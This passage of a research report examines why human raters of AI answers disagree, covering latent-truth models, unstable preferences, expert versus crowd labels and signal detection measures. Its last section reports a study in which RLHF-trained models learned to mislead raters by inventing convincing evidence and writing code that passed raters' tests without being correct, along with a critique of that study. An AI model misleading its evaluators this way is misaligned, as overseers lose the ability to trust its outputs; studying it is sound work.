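where $g$ is the gap between the two items' scores. When the gap is zero, this equals 50% for every rater, good or bad. Close pairs therefore contain almost no information about who is reliable. Crowd-BT is most useful when the same items appear in many comparisons, as in a ranking of nine answers to one prompt. If each answer appears in only one pair, the few votes on that pair have to determine its gap.

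### StableEval

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, apply these ideas to ranking AI systems. Each item is one system's answer, with a hidden quality level such as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The method has five steps:

1. Take a majority vote on each answer as a starting point, and assume at first that raters are nearly perfect.
2. Run EM to estimate the quality levels and each rater's confusion matrix, with a small adjustment (a Dirichlet prior) that keeps estimates from scarce data away from extremes.
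3. Give each answer its expected credit. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being partly correct gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.
4. Average the credit for each system.
5. Resample the answers 1,000 times to get confidence intervals.

Apart from the prior, this method is Dawid-Skene without the final step, which rounds each answer to its most probable level. The paper compares it with a version of Dawid-Skene that includes the rounding. The main test checks whether systems keep their ranks when only a random subset of raters is used. The last three columns give the average standard deviation of a system's rank, so lower values mean more stable ranks.

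| Dataset | What raters judged | Labels | Raters | Systems | Agreement | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | StableEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Preferences between chatbot answers | 6,710 | 65 | 6 | 53.0% | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in conversations with chatbots | 9,571 | 8 | 2 | 84.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS | Whether summaries were factual | 2,859 | 169 | 2 | 77.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
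| MSLR | Quality of medical summaries | 78 | 2 | 6 | 69.2% | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

StableEval had the most stable ranks on MT-Bench and the least stable on MSLR. ConvAbuse and QAGS couldn't separate the methods because each had only two systems, which were far apart. With all raters included, the three methods ranked the MT-Bench systems in the same order.

The MT-Bench result is also hard to interpret. Raters there compared two answers, and the team converted each win to "correct", each tie to "partly correct" and each loss to "incorrect". But an answer that beats one from a weak system can lose to one from a strong system without any rater making a mistake. The conversion treats those votes as judgements of the same answer, so part of the low agreement comes from differences between the opponents but appears in the confusion matrices as rater error. Bonagiri and colleagues tried six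 ways of converting wins, losses and ties and found almost the same ranking each time, but none of the six solves this problem.

In simulations with known answers, Dawid-Skene always had the smallest error in the systems' scores. When 40% of raters were adversarial, the mean squared errors (in thousandths) were 3.5 for Dawid-Skene, 5.5 for StableEval and 8.4 for majority vote. With three labels per answer, majority vote had a smaller error (4.8) than StableEval (5.7), although the paper concludes that StableEval consistently beats majority vote. Many preference datasets have only three votes per pair. These results give little reason to choose StableEval over ordinary Dawid-Skene, although keeping the probabilities instead of rounding them is sensible when answers are doubtful.

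### When votes determine the accuracies

A model is identifiable if only one set of accuracies could have produced the voting pattern. Two raters are too few for this. If they agree on 70% of pairs, their accuracies could be 90% and 75%, or 82% each, or 100% and 70%. StableEval estimates the two MSLR raters' accuracies at 79% and 65%, but these estimates depend on the prior and the starting values as well as the votes.

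Three raters are enough for the one-coin model if all three do better than guessing. If rater 3 guesses, both of that rater's agreement rates are 50% and the calculation for $a_1^2$ becomes zero divided by zero. That leaves only the agreement rate between raters 1 and 2, which isn't enough to determine both of their accuracies. Raters don't all have to judge the same pairs, but enough of their pairs have to overlap.

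Even then, a second solution always fits equally well. Accuracies of 10%, 25% and 35% produce exactly the same agreement rates as 90%, 75% and 65%, with every inferred label reversed. To choose between the two, the project team has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the model can't separate correct labels from deliberately wrong ones if too many raters are adversarial.

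Pairwise agreement rates are not enough for models with more labels, because the confusion matrices contain more unknowns. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reviews what researchers have proved about whether the solution is unique. Dawid and Skene's paper did not guarantee uniqueness. Later work did so for the one-coin model when every rater judges every item, and for models with several labels by using how often each combination of labels occurs among three raters. The 2021 paper describes identifiability as unclear for models that add item difficulty, such as GLAD.

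Three raters give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so nothing is left over to test the assumptions. A fourth rater makes a test possible. If errors are independent and each rater has one accuracy,

$$(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{34}-1) = (2A_{13}-1)(2A_{24}-1) = (2A_{14}-1)(2A_{23}-1)$$

because each product equals $a_1a_2a_3a_4$. If these products differ by more than sampling error, some raters probably share mistakes or tastes that others don't. If they match, the raters could still all share the same mistakes.

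### How shared errors become the truth

If raters are 90% accurate on four in five pairs, but a fluent, wrong answer fools 90% of them on the rest, any two raters will agree 82% of the time on both kinds of pair. The equal-rater formula then gives an accuracy of 90%, and the four-rater test detects no problem, but the raters' true accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. No analysis of these votes can reveal the gap, so the project needs other evidence, which a later part of this report covers.

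The damage can be worse when only some raters share a habit. Suppose rater 1 reads carefully and is right 90% of the time. Rater 2 always picks the longer answer, and rater 3 does so 95% of the time. The longer answer is better on 60% of pairs, so rater 2 is right 60% of the time and rater 3 is right 59% of the time.

| | Agreement with rater 1 | Agreement with rater 2 | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
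|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (careful) | – | 58% | 90% | 58% |
| Rater 2 (always longer) | 58% | – | 60% | 100% |
| Rater 3 (usually longer) | 57.2% | 95% | 59% | 95% |

The estimates correctly measure how often each rater picks the longer answer, rather than the better one, because the method fits whatever best explains the agreement between raters, which here is length. A project that used these estimates to choose raters would dismiss the only careful one.

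Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that independence isn't generally true even for radiologists, since almost all of them recognise an advanced cancer. Passonneau and Carpenter describe shared errors on hard cases, where annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same ones.

### Too few votes per rater

If 1,000 pairs each receive three votes from a pool of 300 people, each person casts an average of ten votes. Someone who is right 75% of the time will get nine or ten out of ten right about 24% of the time, and six or fewer right about 22% of the time. Ten votes would therefore be too few to estimate this person's accuracy well even if the project knew the correct answers, and a latent-truth model has to infer those too.

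On QAGS, StableEval estimates that the ten best workers are between 99.6% and 99.9% accurate, but the 169 workers gave an average of only 17 labels each. If every worker were 90% accurate and gave 17 labels, about 28 would by chance make no mistakes, so such estimates shouldn't be used to decide whom to rehire.

*TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes this kind of overfitting as a weakness of Dawid-Skene and proposes models that share a confusion matrix between raters. For preference pairs, a good way to start is with one shared accuracy, then let individual accuracies differ from the group average only as far as the number of votes justifies. A few known-answer items also help. Whitehill and colleagues recommend fixing their labels during EM, which improves the estimates for everything else.

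### More than one legitimate answer

All of these models assume one correct label per item. Liu and colleagues argue that preference data typically has no such label.

Suppose ten people compare short answers with long ones that are equally accurate. Six prefer short answers, four prefer long ones, and each person votes for their preferred length 90% of the time. People with the same taste agree on 82% of pairs, and people with different tastes agree on 18%. The best-fitting one-coin model estimates accuracy at 90% for the six and 10% for the four. It therefore reverses the votes of the four, so a 6–4 split over taste counts as ten votes for the short answer.

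When people disagree about only some of the pairs, those in the minority are more likely to look like mediocre raters than adversarial ones, and their votes count for less. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that their method could hide genuine minority views in this way. Before fitting a model that assumes one right answer per pair, a project should check whether the low-scoring raters agree with one another, as they will if they share a different taste but not if they are guessing.

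### False confidence on indistinguishable pairs

Latent-truth models can give high confidence to answers on pairs where every rater guessed. Suppose a dataset consists mostly of clear pairs, and a one-coin model estimates that each of five raters is 80% accurate. Each vote for an answer then multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against it divides them by 4.

| Votes | How often coin-flippers produce this split | Model's confidence in the majority's answer |
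|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 62.5% | 80% |
| 4–1 | 31.3% | 98.5% |
| 5–0 | 6.3% | 99.9% |

On pairs where neither answer is better, the one-coin model's average confidence is 87%, and its confidence is above 98% on more than a third of them. The model cannot represent a tie, so it treats every disagreement among raters as a few mistakes about a real difference.

Adding a "no difference" class or item difficulty makes lower confidence possible. With a "no difference" class, the expectation step compares three explanations for a 4–1 vote: the majority is right, the majority is wrong, or everyone guessed. If half the pairs are toss-ups and raters are 80% accurate on the rest, a 4–1 vote has a 43% chance of coming from a toss-up, and the majority's answer has only about a 56% chance of being better. That figure depends heavily on the assumed share of toss-ups. In TASTE, shares from 0% to 53% fitted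 the five-vote splits equally well, so a project with similar data should calculate its confidence under several shares and report the range.

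## Finding the cause of disagreement

To find out why raters disagree, researchers can change only one condition and see whether the votes change. Suppose the five people who split 3–2 on the jumper answers get ten extra minutes, and all five then choose the answer without bleach. The three who had preferred the other answer had probably skimmed past step five. If extra time doesn't change their votes but access to a search engine does, they probably didn't know what bleach does to wool.

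A single pair is too little evidence, because votes also change by chance. A project should take a random sample of pairs and assign raters at random to the old or the new condition. Detecting a rise in pairwise agreement from 60% to 70% takes about 360 pairs, each with two votes per condition, at the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power.

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected sign | What the test can't separate | Remedy |
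|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable judgement | Show the same rater the same pair again | Raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | Carelessness and having no opinion | Offer a "no difference" button; retrain or replace careless raters |
| Framing | Reword the question or prompt but keep its meaning | Votes change more often than on exact repeats | Framing and an unnoticed difference in meaning | Fix the wording, or average over several wordings |
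| Too little time or skill | Add time, a search tool or expertise | Votes move towards one answer and agreement rises | Better judgement and tastes that experts share | Keep the change that helped |
| Different tastes | Compare groups of raters | Agreement is higher within groups than between them | Taste, skill and different readings of the instructions | Keep rater codes and report groups separately |
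| Unclear instructions | Spell out the criteria | Agreement rises on the pairs that the new rule covers | Better understanding and mechanical rule-following | Rewrite the guidelines or ask separate questions |

### Comparing raters with themselves

Repeats are the best place to start, because they show how much disagreement could come from unstable judgement alone. Let $S$ be the probability that a rater makes the same choice twice, and let $q_j$ be the probability that rater $j$ chooses the first answer in a given pair. If the second vote doesn't depend on a memory of the first, then

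$$S - A = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_j)$$

where the variance is across raters and all three terms are averages over pairs. If every rater has the same chance of choosing the first answer, the variance is zero and people disagree with themselves as often as with each other.

Suppose 58% of votes in a large group go to the shorter of two answers. If every person has a 58% chance of choosing it, two raters agree 51% of the time, and a rater who judges the same pair twice makes the same choice 51% of the time. If instead 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones and everyone votes for their preferred length 90% of the time, the votes still split 58–42 and two raters still agree 51% of the time, but each rater repeats their choice 82% of the time.

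A large gap between $S$ and $A$ shows that raters differ in some lasting way, though not necessarily in taste. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will repeat their own choices and keep disagreeing with each other. Something similar may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Each annotator's similarity scores were highly stable on repeated pairs, but Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, perhaps because "similar in meaning" is harder to define. Asking a few raters how they understood the question is the most direct way to check.

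When $S$ is low, repeating some pairs whose outputs obviously differ shows whether raters were careless or just had no opinion on the close pairs.

### Opinions formed on the spot

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies two ideas from survey research to AI training data. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they gave when asked again.

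A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic used the term for findings such as preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher value on the one they rejected. Framing has a similar effect, since people choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" instead of "10% mortality", although the facts are the same. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference partly reflects what the person cares about.

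There is some evidence that people form such opinions when they compare texts. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, and people didn't notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many people don't hold firmly to their choices, but it doesn't show that they chose at random. They may have had a reason at the time and forgotten it, or not looked closely at what the researcher showed them afterwards.

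### Repeated and reworded items in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing a number or any guidelines on what makes an answer good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

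*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a question about trafficking children marked the top. Most of the prompts were deliberately chosen to be borderline.

Ghafouri and colleagues counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the items were nearly the same and the scores differed by at least 15 points.

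| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Answers in their own conversations | Harmfulness of set prompts |
| Several people rated the same item | No | Yes, all 100 |
| One person rated the same item twice | Occasionally | No |
| Inconsistent pairs of ratings | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

These rates probably overstate the instability. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involve prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged to differ in harmfulness, so careful raters should have scored them differently. For PRISM, an appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, not 683, and 55% of the 43,933 are inconsistent. PRISM's opening turns contain up to 48,066 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. If such pairs make up most of the 43,933, the 55% and the similar median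 in the table mainly show that people liked some answers more than others.

The clearest cases are 44 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which one person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated that answer 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by hand:

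| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A model agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

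The 57% for non-attitudes comes from 44 cases selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so it doesn't estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases using their own judgement. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could think of no plausible reason to prefer one score to another. They put all 18 cases involving generic content, such as greetings, in that class. This result follows almost directly from how they defined the categories, though they take it as support for them. They accept that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a very unstable constructed preference can look the same as a non-attitude.

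Participants may also have rated some of the repeats at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side. One of the 44 cases is a reply to someone thanking the model for investment advice, so it must come from after the opening turn. If the model produced the same text twice, the participant saw both copies at once and may have assumed that one had to be better. In opening turns, participants rated up to four answers together, so the score for a plain greeting could also depend on the answers beside it.

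The PluriHarms analysis tests whether people rate a prompt differently when it is reworded. It includes three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to have the same meaning. A person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The averages suggest two kinds of disagreement. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so either the wording shifted scores across the group or people saw a real difference between the requests. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart. Individual scores shifted in both directions, as they would if people's judgements were unstable. Since nobody rated the same prompt twice, the data can't show how much of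 the change in scores came from the new wording.

### The harm verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent half of raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts, or 11.3%. They drew repeated samples of five from all raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The less consistent half gave a different verdict from all raters on 11 prompts. The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure appears to add the 17 and the 11 together.

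Their measure of consistency is also doubtful. For each rater, it divides the variance of scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected for a random set of prompts. But prompts on the same theme range from mild to dangerous, and a good rater should score them differently. If each theme had a similar range of severity, a rater who judged prompts only by severity would score about 1, the same as one who answered at random. A rater who gave every prompt about self-harm the same high score would look perfectly consistent.

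The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. With so many borderline prompts, a shift of that size is bound to move some across the 50-point line. The choice of raters therefore affects safety labels, but the result doesn't show that the removed raters had no real opinions.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain inconsistent ratings, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items. They also argue against relying on a better statistical model to absorb the noise, because a missing opinion, an opinion that depends on context and a misread task need different remedies, and a single noise term would hide which one is needed. This is a good argument for running separate tests, even for someone who doubts their four categories.

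They argue that errors would not average out over many votes because the errors lean towards calling prompts less harmful. A shared bias would survive averaging, but their evidence for it comes from the doubtful consistency measure. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also answer the suggestion that human feedback will matter less in future by pointing out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on it. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference datasets, or whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

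### Experts and crowd workers

A rater who gives the same verdict each time a pair is repeated may still lack the knowledge to judge it. To test for this, a project can give the same pairs to people with more expertise. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items, counting ties as a separate verdict.

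With only two people per group, half of the expert verdicts would depend on a tie-breaking rule. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The experts and crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a similar comparison on MT-Bench, between the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, the corresponding figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

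These figures don't show that expertise made a difference, because two pairs of raters from the same group would also disagree sometimes. If all four raters were equally skilled and each chose the more popular answer 66% of the time, the other answer 16.5% of the time and a tie 17.5% of the time, two raters would agree on 49% of items. When the raters within each pair agreed, the two pairs would name opposite winners about 10% of the time, slightly more often than the experts and crowd workers did.

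A better test would use the items on which two of the four raters chose one answer and two chose the other. Four raters can be divided into two pairs in three ways, only one of which puts the two experts together and the two crowd workers together. If expertise made no difference, about a third of the two-two splits would fall between the experts and the crowd workers. A clearly higher share would be evidence of a difference between the groups. The project would still need to check some of the answers independently to find out whether the groups differ in skill or taste.

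### Why six models kept their ranks

The experts and crowd workers disagreed over individual answers but ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order. Each model's rank depends on its average over thousands of comparisons, so if experts reverse some verdicts in a model's favour and about as many against it, its win rate hardly changes. Switching groups moved win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

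Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models 4 points apart have about a 6% chance of swapping, and two models 1.1 points apart have about a 34% chance. Adding models to the same range of win rates narrows the gaps and gives more pairs a chance to swap. With even spacing, the chance of at least one swap is 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty.

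The exact figures are less certain than they look. The 28% chance of a swap assumes that the six models are evenly spaced, but the gaps between them are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps, the same formula gives about 60%. Jha's bootstrap of the real data gives a number close to 28%, but this match is probably a coincidence. The reasoning about crowded rankings still holds, and a stable ranking is poor evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

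The choice between crowd and expert raters matters more when each label is used separately. Three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. A judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which raters the project hired.

### Inferring causes from the answers

Running a new experiment for every possible cause is expensive, so researchers sometimes read the answers and infer why people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues did this for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted preferences as diverging if raters chose different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of cause from 100 examples in each dataset, and a disagreement could have more than one cause.

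| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
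| A model's stated inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Three of the researchers independently coded 50 new examples from each dataset, with a kappa of about 0.6 for choosing exactly the same set of causes. That is reasonable for such a complicated task, but it only shows that they noticed similar features in the answers. Two answers can differ in length without that being why people disagreed. To check, the researchers could code pairs on which raters agreed and see whether large differences in length are less common there, or shorten the longer answer and collect new votes.

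The selection also leaves out pairs on which every rater had only a slight preference, where guessing is most likely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preference. This may be true of strong disagreements, but the selected pairs provide little evidence about weaker ones.

### Testing the instructions

If raters disagree because they weigh the criteria differently, clearer instructions should help on some pairs of answers more than others. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to find those pairs. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair each principle favoured.

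If two principles favour different answers, raters need to know which has priority. Principles conflicted in this way on 15% to 20% of pairs in two safety datasets. If no principle favours either answer, the project may need a new rule, or the answers may be equally good. If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, the written principles are enough to decide, and raters should choose that answer.

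Human labels contradicted the principles in 28.9% of these settled cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, which collected separate verdicts on safety and helpfulness, the figure was 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling such choices arbitrary. They chose the 21 principles because neither dataset came with a complete list, so the raters weren't breaking rules they had been given. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

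The method is more useful for planning an experiment. Researchers can write a priority rule for two principles that often conflict and give it to half of the raters. If the rule works, their agreement should rise on pairs where those principles conflict and stay about the same elsewhere. Researchers should also ask some raters to explain their choices, to check that they aren't applying the rule mechanically.

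### When disagreement is information

Some disagreement remains when raters have enough time, know the subject and understand the instructions. Researchers who take a perspectivist approach argue that projects should keep this disagreement, because a majority vote erases legitimate differences between people. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms on this principle. They found, for example, that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, a difference that a safety label based on the majority would hide.

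However, the group differences they measured were small. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Comparing a few demographic groups could also easily miss real differences in taste. It may work better to group people by how they vote on one set of pairs, then check whether those groups still disagree on a new set.

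Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a rating counts as a perspective only if it reflects a reasonably stable opinion. Training a model to match one person's ratings makes little sense if that person would give different ones tomorrow. They accept some inconsistency, since someone who chooses the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth using.

Neither of their datasets is enough to determine how much disagreement meets this standard, because that requires both $S$ and $A$ for the same items and each dataset allows only one.

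If repeats reveal stable groups, rater codes are also useful for training. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous votes are not enough to learn the average reward across people with different tastes. A 60–40 split could mean that everyone slightly prefers the same answer, or that 60% strongly prefer one answer and 40% strongly prefer the other. The paper also shows that linking each vote to one other vote by the same person is enough to improve on standard DPO.

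## Checking whether raters who agree are right

Agreement measures reliability, not correctness, because raters can share the same mistakes. To find out how often raters are right, researchers have to give them some tasks with known answers.

Questions with known answers also show how far raters share their mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had members of the public answer short factual questions. Individual answers were right 79.8% of the time. A majority vote among three people was right 81.7% of the time on the 180 test questions, compared with the 89% expected if everyone had been equally likely to get any question wrong. People tended to get the same questions wrong, so extra votes corrected few mistakes.

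### Test tasks as hard as the real ones

Easy items with known answers work as attention checks, but they are poor evidence of accuracy on difficult pairs. The test items should be about as hard for the raters as the real ones, and the project still needs a reliable way to know their answers.

One solution is to use questions that specialists can answer but the raters can't. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed this design for studying how people could supervise AI systems that outperform them. A team can also give raters much less time than the people who worked out the answers had. It can run hidden tests on computer programs, and in ordinary text it can plant the kinds of mistakes models really make.

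To check whether the test pairs are as hard as the real pairs, the project can compare how raters behave on each. If they agree on 85% of the test pairs but only 62% of the real ones, the test is probably too easy and will overstate their accuracy. Similar agreement, time taken and use of the tie button suggest that the two sets are equally hard but don't prove it, since raters could share more mistakes on one set than on the other.

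### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

Accuracy alone may not show whether raters can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, or can but approve nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separates these two problems.

Suppose raters judge single answers as acceptable or not. The hit rate $H$ is the share of correct answers they approve, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of wrong answers they approve. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", and bias, written $c$, are

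$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A rater who approves correct and wrong answers equally often has a $d'$ of 0. A negative $c$ means that the rater leans towards approval.

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives raters 100 correct and 100 wrong answers from an old model, then 100 of each from a new model that is no more accurate but sounds more confident.

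| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval | Judgements that are right | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 69% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| New model, if tone only makes raters more lenient | 84% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| New model, if its mistakes are also harder to spot | 76% | 58% | 67% | 59% | 0.5 | −0.45 |

Approval rises by 17 points in both versions of the new model, although neither gives more correct answers than the old model. In the second row, sensitivity is unchanged, so the developer could fix the problem by telling raters to be stricter. In the third row, stricter raters would reject more good answers along with the bad ones. Distinguishing these two rows with the usual 80% power takes about 230 correct and 230 wrong answers for each.

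Experts in *EduPanel* (2026) reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They therefore approved 90% of the correct assessments ($H$) and 56% of the erroneous ones ($F$), which gives a $d'$ of about 1.1 and a $c$ of about −0.7. They had some ability to spot errors but were reluctant to object. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but also wrongly flagged about 29% of the correct assessments.

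When raters compare two answers, general leniency cancels out because it helps both equally. A cue that only one answer has, such as a confident tone, does not cancel. If it gives the wrong answer an advantage $b$, measured on the same scale as $d'$, the standard model predicts

$$P(\text{correct choice}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'-b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of the normal curve below a given point. With a $d'$ of 1 and no such cue, raters pick the correct answer 76% of the time. If $b$ is 0.5 they do so 64% of the time, and if $b$ is 1.5 only 36% of the time. At that point the mistake is a shared error.

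### The dispute over models that mislead raters

If training rewards whatever raters approve, a model could learn to produce mistakes that raters don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two kinds of task with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, saw the story, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had decided which answers were correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Hidden tests, 34 per problem on average, determined whether the program worked.

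The team trained the reading model in two ways, once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model built from human judgements of arguments about such stories. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students themselves usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The raters then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

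| Task and reward | Time limit | Change in approval | Rater error rate, before and after | False-alarm rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 3 minutes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 3 minutes | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

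The models' accuracy barely changed. The false-alarm rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, which makes the comparison fair. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

Greater leniency alone can't explain these results, because it would also have raised approval of correct answers. If about half of the reading answers were correct both before and after training, the change in false alarms (wrong answers approved) equals the change in approval plus the change in rater errors. The change in hits (correct answers approved) equals the change in approval minus the change in rater errors. For the general reward, false alarms rose by about 17 points and hits by only 2. For the task-specific reward, false alarms rose by about 22 points and hits fell by about 10. In both cases, the raters became less able to tell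 correct answers from wrong ones.

Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the study. During training, the software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments). GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not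 check it against the text.

Chandna and colleagues first reran the reading task with the general reward and got a similar result: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The model had also learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%.)

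They also tried the new model with the old problems put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone did not reproduce the original pattern. They did not test whether the newer model or the added reasoning made the difference.

The re-examination has important limits, since Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did no human study. They found that about 30% of the programming problems were also too long for the training software, but they did not retrain that model. According to their post, Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic, since real raters often can't check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the setup as standard practice. The human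 raters in the study could also consult the story, so they had more information than the reward model meant to stand in for them.

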